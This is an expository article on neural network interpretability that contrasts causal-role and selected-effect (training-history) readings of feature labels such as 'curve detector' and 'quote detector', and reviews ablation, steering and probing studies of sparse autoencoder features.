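# Training history and function labels in neural network interpretability

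## Features, labels and the two meanings of function

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, which are set by an automatic training process. Nobody writes out the steps by which the network recognises a dog or continues a sentence, and its builders cannot simply read those steps off the numbers afterwards. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, tries to identify the network's parts, what each part does and how they interact to produce its outputs.

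Interpretability researchers name the parts they find in a network, calling a unit in an image model a "curve detector" or a pattern of activity in a language model a "deception feature". These names are function labels, which describe what a part is for. Philosophers of biology have distinguished two meanings of "what a part is for" since the 1970s. The phrase can mean what the part now contributes to the working of the whole, or the past effect that explains why the part is there. In a trained network, function in the second sense depends on the training history, which is the sequence of data, errors and adjustments that produced the network. The same part can have different functions under the two meanings.

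### How training forms a network, and how researchers divide it up

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. At the start of training they are random, and so the outputs are noise. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, and a formula, the loss, turns the gap between the actual outputs and the wanted ones into a single number. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The program then computes, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the weight's gradient, and the program moves every weight a small step against it:

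new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

If a weight stands at 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.48. The program repeats this for batch after batch, often many thousands of times. The procedure is gradient descent. People choose the data, the loss and the general layout of the network, but they do not choose its inner parts. Those take shape because changes in their direction lowered the loss, or as by-products of changes that did. (Whether this makes gradient descent a kind of selection, comparable to natural selection, is a separate dispute.)

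After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an output, vary with the input. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for each word it processes, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that early work on image models suggested that single neurons encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. This match between neurons and attributes came into question in larger models. Many researchers now suppose that networks hold features "in superposition", which means that each feature is a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, and that the directions are almost but not exactly at right angles. A 4,000-dimensional space has room for only 4,000 directions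 at exact right angles, but for vastly more that come close. Features whose directions are not at exact right angles interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are active at once.

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations recorded from the first. Its first half takes in a list of activations x and computes a strength f for every entry in a large dictionary, say 50,000 entries. Its second half multiplies each strength by that entry's direction d and adds up the results to rebuild x:

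x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant baseline. In the basic design, the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a few entries have to account for any one x. Each entry is a candidate feature.

The experimenter sets the size of the dictionary and the weight of the penalty, and both affect the resulting features. With a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between these decompositions, and they question whether a single correct one exists. This makes it awkward to assign a history to a dictionary entry. The model's training acted on the weights that produce the activity the entry summarises, not on the entry itself.

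The entries come without labels. To label one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the entry is most active and looks for what they share. If the top twenty all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher labels the entry the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Often a language model reads the passages and proposes the label. At this stage the evidence shows only which inputs go with strong activity. Calling the entry a "detector" goes further, because it implies that the entry's function is to detect those inputs.

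Williams and colleagues recommend that the field follow philosophers in distinguishing the vehicle of a representation (the inner component, such as a direction) from its content (the thing outside that it stands for, such as a bridge). They define a representation as an inner component "whose function is to encode information" about something external. Under that definition, to write that a feature represents bridges is to make a claim about the feature's function.

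### Why pumping is the heart's function

Biologists often make claims about a part's function, and Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, identifies two properties that make these claims puzzling. They appear to explain why the part is there, and they set a norm, so that a diseased kidney can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Any theory of function also has to separate a part's function from its other effects. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound. Nearly everyone agrees that only the pumping is its function, but philosophers disagree about why.

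*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) starts from how scientists explain a system's complicated abilities, which is by breaking them down into simpler abilities of its parts and showing how these are organised. An assembly line, for example, is explained by listing what each station does and in what order. A part's causal-role function is the ability that such an explanation relies on. More precisely, part x has the function of doing F in system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, when x can do F in s and A adequately explains the capacity to do G partly by citing x's ability to do F. For the heart, s is the circulatory system, G is transporting food, oxygen and wastes, and F is pumping. The definition does not depend on where hearts came from or whether circulation is good for the animal.

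*Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994), by a philosopher and a biologist, argues that anatomists already use a notion very close to this one. An anatomist who analyses how a fish's jaw crushes things establishes what each muscle does when it contracts. That finding still holds if the fish turns out to use the same jaw to produce mating sounds.

The rival account defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is F when X is there because it does F, and F is a result of X's being there. He meant the formula to cover tools as well as organs, but it is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample whose force Wright later conceded. A man grips a pole, his grip lets an electric current run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. The formula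 implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through.

Later versions specify the kind of history that counts. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) restates a definition from Millikan's 1984 book. Roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, and it exists because they did. An item can also have a function because it comes from a device with a function of its own. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, so the genes for building such hearts spread. Philosophers call this kind of function selected-effect function, or etiological function, from the Greek word for cause.

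Cummins thought that no such explanation could work, because a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping cannot have caused it to be there. He also thought that natural selection does not solve this problem, since an animal's genetic plan will build the organ regardless of what the organ later does. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, accepts this argument for an individual heart but rejects it for hearts as a kind. A heart's own pumping did not produce it, but the pumping of earlier hearts helped determine which of the genetic plans generated by mutation survived, and one of those plans built this heart. This seems right as an explanation of why there are hearts, but it does not yet show that the same history explains anything about how a heart behaves today.

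### Thumping, malformation and a heart without ancestors

On the selected-effect account, thumping is not a function of the heart, because hearts did not spread by thumping. Garson mentions an awkward exception in which a doctor hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and saves the patient's life, so the sound is now part of the reason this heart still exists. Wright's formula seems to count the sound as a function of that heart, but Neander's requirement excludes it because one rescue does not amount to natural selection for noisy hearts.

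Cummins has to give a less definite answer. Thumping does not help explain circulation, but his definition allows one to analyse a different capacity, the circulatory system's capacity to produce a rhythmic noise, and cite the heart's beat in the explanation. He argues that this analysis has little value because the abilities that do the explaining are hardly simpler than the ability they explain and hardly different in kind from it, and hardly any organisation is needed to get from one to the other. He admits that this is a matter of degree. He also allows that noise-making could be a function of the heart in an analysis of some psychological capacity that draws on regular thumps. A causal-role label for part of a network also depends on which capacity is being analysed. "This component tracks rhyme" is incomplete until the researcher names the capacity of the model, such as finishing a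 couplet, that the tracking helps to explain.

The accounts disagree about a heart so malformed that it cannot pump. For Millikan, pumping is still its function because of the hearts it descends from, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans, so it makes sense to call the heart defective. For Cummins, a part can only have a function it is capable of performing, so pumping is not this heart's function and the heart cannot be failing at it. Millikan and Neander also argued that without selected effects, biologists could not even classify the malformed organ as a heart.

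Amundson and Lauder have a good answer to that last charge. Mammalian heart muscle has individual cells connected electrically at specialised discs, and no other tissue looks like it, so an anatomist could identify a heart under the microscope even if it had never pumped anything. But identifying the organ this way does not establish that it ought to pump, and Amundson and Lauder accept that causal-role function does not apply to purpose and dysfunction. Some who favour Cummins's approach reply that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others that abnormal functioning is just statistically atypical functioning. For a machine, one can also take the standard of correct functioning from the task people deploy it for.

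Millikan raises the hardest case for her own view, in which scattered molecules come together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. Later discussions call this double Swampman. The organ in its chest would pump, and on Cummins's account it would have the same function as the original person's heart, but on Millikan's it would have none because it is not a copy of anything. She accepts this result and compares the organ to fool's gold, which looks like gold but has a different underlying nature. She holds that invented cases do not refute theoretical definitions, such as hers or the definition of gold by its atomic number. She adds that nothing so intricate has ever existed in the actual world without the right kind of history.

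Amundson and Lauder use the same defence for causal-role function. Critics had objected that, under Cummins's definition, clouds have the function of making rain. Amundson and Lauder reply that if miraculous creatures are no evidence against the selected-effects account, then whimsical analyses that no scientist would carry out are no evidence against the causal-role account.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are often answering different questions. Millikan separates having a function from functioning as something. A rock can function as a paperweight although that is not what it is for, and she thinks Cummins has described "functioning as" rather well. Amundson and Lauder are content to leave selected effects to fields such as the study of animal behaviour. Their stronger objection is that biologists can rarely establish what past selection favoured in a particular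 structure, whereas an anatomist can measure what a muscle does. Networks differ from animals in this respect because engineers can save copies of a network during training.

### Functions and meaning

Selected-effect functions are also used in the philosophy of mind, in teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what an inner state represents depends on its function. The usual example is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. A passing fly sets off the inner signal that triggers the strike, and so would a pellet on a thread. If the signal meant whatever causes it, it would mean pellets as well as flies, and the frog could never be mistaken. Most philosophers think that a state which cannot be mistaken does not represent anything. Teleosemantic theories usually rely on history here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its 2022 revision,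 a part can have a selected-effect function that it fails to perform, but it cannot have the causal-role function of doing something that it has no disposition to do. On Millikan's version of the theory, the frog's tongue-striking mechanism was selected for getting food, and for past strikes to feed the frog, the signal had to correspond to food within reach. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that spot, and it is false when a pellet sets it off. Philosophers still argue over whether the content should be food, a fly or any small dark moving thing, and an appeal to selection does not obviously decide between them.

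### What "detects" commits a researcher to

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "detects deception" because its top passages all show people lying, then finds that it also responds strongly to descriptions of surprise parties. If the label was meant to describe a causal role, it was wrong or at least too narrow. The feature responds to concealment in general, and the researcher should rename it. If the label was meant to describe a selected effect, it may still be correct. Perhaps training shaped the feature to pick out lies because this lowered the loss, and its activity on surprise parties is a misfire, like the frog's strike at the pellet. The verb "detects" fits both readings, and the researcher cannot tell from the list of top passages which is true.

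The difference hardly matters for much practical work. Someone who wants to know what the model will do when they remove or amplify the feature needs to know its present causal role, and can experiment on the finished network to find it. The difference matters when a claim implies a mistake. Saying that the feature misfired on the surprise party, or that the model wrongly represented the hosts as liars, assumes a standard that the feature's actual behaviour can fail to meet. A causal role alone does not provide that standard, but training history is one possible source.

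## Separating the claims that a feature label makes

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. Suppose a language model that writes Python contains a component that becomes active at quotation marks, and a researcher labels it "quote detector". That label can express four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

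### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The response claim is that the component is active when a quotation mark is present and inactive otherwise. To support it, the researcher has to record the component's activity on many inputs, with and without quotation marks. A list of the passages that activate the component most strongly is not enough, because it leaves out every quotation mark at which the component was inactive.

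The causal claim is that the component's activity changes what the model does, for instance by making the matching closing quotation mark more likely. A component can respond perfectly to quotation marks even if no later part of the network uses its activity. To test this claim, the researcher therefore has to intervene, by removing the activity (ablation) or adding to it (steering), or at least trace the weights that lead from the component towards the output.

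The selection claim is that training kept the component because of something it did, such as lowering the loss at closing quotation marks. This claim needs evidence about training, such as checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training data, or repeated runs with something changed. The evidence has to connect the component's survival to that effect. Showing that the component appeared during training is not enough, because by-products of other changes appear then too.

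The content claim is that the component's activity represents something, such as whether a string is still open, and so can misrepresent it. To support this claim, a researcher needs evidence that the component responds to that condition and that the network uses the component's activity, as well as a standard for what counts as an error. If a selected effect sets that standard, as in most teleosemantic theories, the researcher must also establish the selection claim.

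Some labels show which claim their author had in mind. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small language models. The most common label, "plural nouns", names an input, while "promotes plural verbs", which the experts gave to 18 features, names an effect on the output. "Detector" is less clear, so its meaning has to be judged from the evidence researchers offer when they use it.

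### The seven arguments for curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In an early layer, they found a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron responding to a different orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors and recommended using the same seven to assess other features.

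Four of the arguments concern what the neurons respond to. When the researchers adjusted an image step by step to increase a neuron's activity, they reliably produced a picture of a curve. Photographs that strongly activated a neuron contained curves at the expected angle, and those that moderately activated it contained less perfect curves. Drawn curves also activated the neurons strongly, while straight lines and sharp corners did not. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation became active, and together the family covered all orientations.

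The remaining three concern how the neurons are connected. The weights leading into a curve detector from a simpler one of similar orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, so the researchers could work out a procedure for finding curves from them. The outgoing weights connect the curve detector to neurons for circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a circuit by hand to follow the procedure they had worked out, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

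None of the seven pieces of evidence concerns training. The first uses an optimisation procedure, but that procedure changes the image, not the network. The handmade circuit is especially informative because its weights were set without gradient descent. Its resemblance to the original is good evidence about how the original works now, but not about why training kept it.

In a follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and his co-authors observed that people who disagree about whether a neuron detects something may have different claims in mind. They divided their own claims into causality, generality, purity and family. Causality means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. This concerns the input's effect on the neuron, so it is part of the response claim described above. Generality means that the neuron tolerates changes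 of colour, texture and radius. Purity means that it has no important second use, and family means that the neurons together cover all orientations.

The curve detector article also says, "It's not like we optimized these neurons to be curve detectors!" Training rewarded correct categories rather than curve detection, and the detectors "fell out of gradient descent". According to the article, then, nobody set curve detection as a target. The selection claim could still be true, just as hearts were selected for pumping although nobody set that as a target. Training may have kept the neurons because detecting curves helped the network classify photographs, but the article's experiments do not test whether it did.

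### Quote detectors and harmful-request features

More recent laboratory papers use stronger methods, but mostly on the same kind of question. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest set of parts that could close a string with the right quotation mark, and found one with 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. The "quote detector" is positive at both single and double quotation marks, and the "quote type classifier" is positive at double marks and negative at single ones. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the quote detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's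 value to the place where the string must close.

The evidence for these names is recorded activity, the weights, and interventions showing that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the task. This evidence supports the response claim and the causal claim very well. Gao and colleagues also used the training data, but only as a sample of text. They replaced the activity of the parts they removed with its average over that text, and they checked whether the names still fitted on this wider range of text. The names fitted exactly for some parts but not for others. Both uses concern the behaviour of the finished network, and neither compares it with earlier checkpoints.

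The same name can also apply to more than one component. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses "quote detector" for two neurons in this circuit, one active at double quotation marks and the other at single ones. It also describes a "speech-verb detector" in a different sparse model that fires on verbs of speaking. "Is" and "are" push that neuron's activation well below zero, but the name doesn't describe this negative response.

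In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) labelled features of Claude 3.5 Haiku by reading passages on which each was active. They call the short labels "very rough interpretations". They fixed the labels before measuring the effects of intervening on the features, which guards against fitting the label to the result.

Lindsey and colleagues do propose a training history in one case. Some features respond to particular dangers, such as software backdoors, mostly in text like that used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other features take input from these and respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in transcripts of conversations with an assistant. The researchers suggest that the model learned the separate dangers in pretraining, and that finetuning, the later stage that turns it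 into an assistant, combined them into general "harmful request" features.

This is presented as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Where a feature is active today describes the finished model, not the model before finetuning. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data also contained very few refusal features, but a dictionary trained on almost no refusals has little chance to learn a feature for them, whatever the model contains. A direct test would examine the model before finetuning.

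*Base LLMs refuse too* reports a test of this kind on other companies' models. Models that had only been pretrained refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both refused 3% of harmless ones. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, finetuning strengthened a refusal mechanism that already existed. So the fact that refusal features are most active in chat transcripts is not enough to show that refusal began in finetuning. The account of Claude could still be right, and recent pretraining data may itself include chatbot refusals.

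### Do labels tacitly cite training?

The labels "curve detector" and "quote detector" don't implicitly refer to training, although training produced the parts they name and "detector" sounds like a word for a purpose. One can test this by replacing each label with a plain description of what the part does now and checking whether this loses anything the researchers argued for. Describing curve detectors as neurons that "respond to curves and feed neurons for shapes that contain curves" preserves all seven of Olah and colleagues' arguments. The quote detector label also passes the test.

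The objection is stronger against some of the sentences around the labels. Olah and colleagues note that a network trained on these photographs has to tell apart a hundred kinds of dog, "and so, unsurprisingly, it develops" many neurons "dedicated to" dogs. The word "so" presents the task as the reason the neurons exist. They also suggest that a network spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs to save neurons for more important work. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence given with them is about responses and weights. The first could be reworded as "many neurons respond to parts of dogs", which the same evidence supports but which no longer explains why the neurons exist.

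The word "misfire" is a subtler case. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the curve neurons had responded to them. When he and his co-authors weighted each level of activity by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. They had independent evidence of labelling errors, because tracing the activity back to the previous layer revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. In the other cases, "misfire" may mean only that the neuron departs from its usual pattern, a claim that doesn't depend on its training history. If they mean that the neuron fails to perform its function, they do not say what gives it that function.

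Olah and colleagues come closest to giving evidence about training in observations separate from the seven arguments. They found curve detectors in several image networks with different architectures, including AlexNet and VGG19, and saw some low-level features form again when they trained networks from scratch. They call this evidence anecdotal. The recurrence makes it unlikely that the neurons are an accident of one training run, but a by-product that training reliably creates would also recur.

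### Six levels of claim, none of them historical

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), sets out six levels of claim about a feature. In their scheme, a "decoder" is any procedure for reading a feature's value from the activations.

| Level | What the researcher has to show |
| --- | --- |
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value better than a guess that ignores the activations |
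| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to within a stated error |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts what happens in new situations that played no part in building it |

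L1 is weak because a great deal of information may sit in a layer without the network using it. L2 depends on the choice of decoder, as one of the survey's examples shows. Let a layer with a single dimension store two features, each on (1) or off (0), as

h = f₁ − f₂

One decoder reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It goes wrong only when both are on, because h is then zero. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the share of its variance that this decoder recovers is

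R² = 1 − p / (1 − p)

which is about 0.99 when p is 1%. A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, never gets beyond 0.5, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear decoders might conclude that the features were barely there.

Shi and colleagues stress that a claim at one level does not imply the claims at lower levels. The seven arguments for curve detectors cover levels from response up to nearly L6, since the handmade circuit tests whether the researchers understood the mechanism. Gao and colleagues provide a clearer example of L6 with another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and it did.

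None of the six levels depends on training history, so two networks with identical weights would get the same result at every level, even if they were trained on different data and their training took a different course. The selection claim is therefore separate from these levels, rather than a seventh one above L6. A researcher might have a full L6 account of a component without knowing why training kept it, or might know from checkpoints roughly when and why it formed without understanding its mechanism.

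### How automatic labels misdescribe responses

When a language model proposes the labels, researchers usually have another model grade them. The grader sees a label and some passages and predicts where the feature is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) points out that this leaves little human oversight. The paper separates faults in the label from faults in the feature. If a label misses a word ending or topic that the passages share, better labelling can fix it, but no label will fit a feature that is active on unrelated passages.

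A label can accurately describe the passages that activate a feature most strongly and still overstate how reliably the feature responds to similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this reliability in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores (0.9 or above), 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages do not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which may have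 favoured simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew larger.

Absorption is a kind of low sensitivity with a known cause. A mathematics feature doesn't activate on algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates instead. The autoencoder's loss encourages this. Suppose a passage about algebra produces the activation x = m + a, where m and a are perpendicular unit vectors. The vector m represents mathematics in general, and a represents what is specific to algebra. Two dictionary entries pointing along m and a can rebuild x with strengths of 1 each, at a penalty proportional to 2. A single entry pointing along m + a can rebuild x equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The solution with the lower penalty leaves the mathematics entry inactive.

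The gap on algebra comes from how the autoencoder was trained, and the model itself may handle algebra correctly. Anyone who reads the label as a statement of function could easily mistake this gap for a malfunction of the mathematics feature.

An accurate label can also fail to identify a single feature. McCann found 235 different labels among the 722 features, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. According to the experts' notes, some of these were active mainly in scientific text, while others predicted words such as "are" and "were". A training history that explains one of these features may not explain the other 100. On average, knowing the label leaves a reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but did not test this.

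### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If clear labels were evidence of training, an untrained network should yield few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose starting weights are public. They trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored how well the labels predicted the features' activity.

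In the larger models, trained and untrained networks had similar scores. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower. In a control, a trained model received random noise instead of a consistent code for each word, and the scores fell to near chance.

Part of the explanation may lie in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active directions:

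x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Multiplying by any fixed matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions change, but the same few strengths z remain. A random network can therefore pass on patterns already in its input, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks may also sharpen such patterns, but they do not settle which effect matters more.

The autoencoder can also add structure of its own. Shi and colleagues summarise a result from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

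Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks that the usual scores did not show. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract.

Training has not kept or discarded anything in an untrained network, so the network's features have no selected effects from training. Yet labels can predict the activity of these features about as well as they do in a trained network. A high labelling score is therefore almost no evidence for the selection claim. Before treating a label as a trace of training, a researcher should check whether a comparable feature appears in the same network with random weights. If none does, training probably produced the feature, though it could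 still be a by-product of something else that lowered the loss.

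## Testing what a component does in the finished network

To establish a component's causal-role function, a researcher has to change its activity and measure the effect on something the network can do. This requires only the finished network.

### Choosing a capacity

Because a causal-role function is relative to a capacity, the researcher has to name the capacity before running a test. "Handles deception" is too vague to measure. "Answers factual questions falsely when told to" is better, and for true-or-false questions the model's answer depends on a single number:

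margin = score for "True" − score for "False"

These scores are logits, the raw numbers a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting them into probabilities. A positive margin means "True" is the more probable answer.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend stating the exact quantity first because different kinds of evidence bear on different questions about it. Refusal is one of their examples. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activity whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is readable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it, since something earlier in the network could affect both. If changing the layer's activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer does influence refusal, at least for the prompts and kind of change tested. It may not be the only mechanism,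 and the result may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals).

### Ablation

To ablate a sparse autoencoder feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the model's activations and lets the later layers run on what is left:

new activations = h − f·d

Here h is the list of activations, f is the feature's strength, and d is its direction. If the capacity gets worse, the feature contributes to it under the conditions tested. The feature may still contribute if the capacity doesn't change, because another component may have made up for the loss.

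Ablation is also less uniform than the word suggests. Some researchers set a component's activity to zero, some replace it with its average over many texts, and some swap in its activity from another prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. Take two statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. Let the component's activity be a on the true one and a′ on the false one, with m halfway between. Replacing a with some value v then gives a dose of

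λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

At λ = 1 the component's activity is unchanged. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 its activity is what the false statement normally produces. Suppose the activity is 6 for the true statement (a) and 2 for the false one (a′). Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, well past the false statement's value. Replacing it with an overall average of 5 gives λ = 0.5, which leaves half of the signal. Two researchers who both report ablating this component could therefore get very different results.

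### Steering in both directions

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

new activations = h + c·d

A positive strength c amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Testing several strengths shows whether the behaviour rises and falls steadily with the feature. If it does, the feature probably influences the behaviour in the direction its label implies. However, steering can push the feature's activity far beyond its usual level, so this result alone does not establish what the feature contributes to ordinary text.

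*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) compared feature labels with steering effects in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as expected. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it changed "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

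A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" turned out to be active on the token "coff", so it responded to mentions of coffins as well as coffee shops. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin. With the feature at a strength of −20, it avoided that word and used others such as "casket". This makes sense if the feature promotes the token "coff" and would be hard to explain if it represented coffee. Its inputs and effects both support renaming it after the token.

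These are selected examples based on individual completions, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues also found that the result can depend on how strongly a feature is amplified. Amplifying a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at strength 6. A researcher who tried only one strength could easily have misjudged either feature.

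### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a more systematic test on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They gave one feature the working label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers that typically began "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". They steered it at five strengths on eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", collected 12 answers per question at each strength, and counted the answers containing a disclaimer. For scale, the activation vector in that layer has an average norm of about 1,577 over the prompts.

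If the label described the feature's causal role, suppressing the feature would make disclaimers rarer, and amplifying it would leave them at least as common as before.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of vocabulary (unsteered = 1) | Answers with varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
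| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

The suppression results fit the label only loosely. At −500 the text was still coherent and disclaimers became only somewhat rarer, while at −1000 the text was deteriorating. The amplification results contradict the label, since at +500 the model mostly stopped disclaiming and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

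Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words at +500, so breakdown of the text does not fully explain the change. Philosophical vocabulary also became rare when the researchers amplified a second feature, labeled "metaphysical questions", to +1000, but 88.9% of those answers were loops or word salad. Still, only 12 of the 96 answers from the disclaimer feature at +500 were free of repetition. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short answers and for the same word or character many times in a row, flagged none of the 96. The sweep is therefore good evidence against the original label but weak evidence that this model has a second, coherent way of speaking.

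To find a better label, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed 12 of the +500 answers to two separate runs of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, without revealing that the answers came from steering. Both runs returned the description "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The words "any topic" are explained by the inclusion of answers to requests for a soup recipe and tyre-changing instructions. Two more runs, given the unsteered answers on which the feature was most active, described introspective self-reflection and did not mention AI disclaimers. Introspection appears in the descriptions of both sets of answers, so the data best support a label like "introspective talk". Such talk usually seems to take the form of disclaimers when the model under study answers questions about itself.

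A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it, another small chat model, gave cleaner results. Suppressing it to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the use of a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The answers that still contained disclaimers also used "we", so the new voice did not simply replace the old one. Still, a label that mentions only disclaimers misses most of the effect. Nobody knows how common such cases are. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features using a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, but steering it produced broken text.

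### Tracing what the network uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the features that a probe reads. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements incorrectly. Their probe still distinguished the true statements from the false ones, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

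The researchers then ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and once by a gradient-based estimate of how much a small change in the feature would alter the True/False margin. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Ablating 54 shared features flipped 27%. The probe's reading shifted more when the researchers removed the probe-only features (0.24) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05). The model still answered "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

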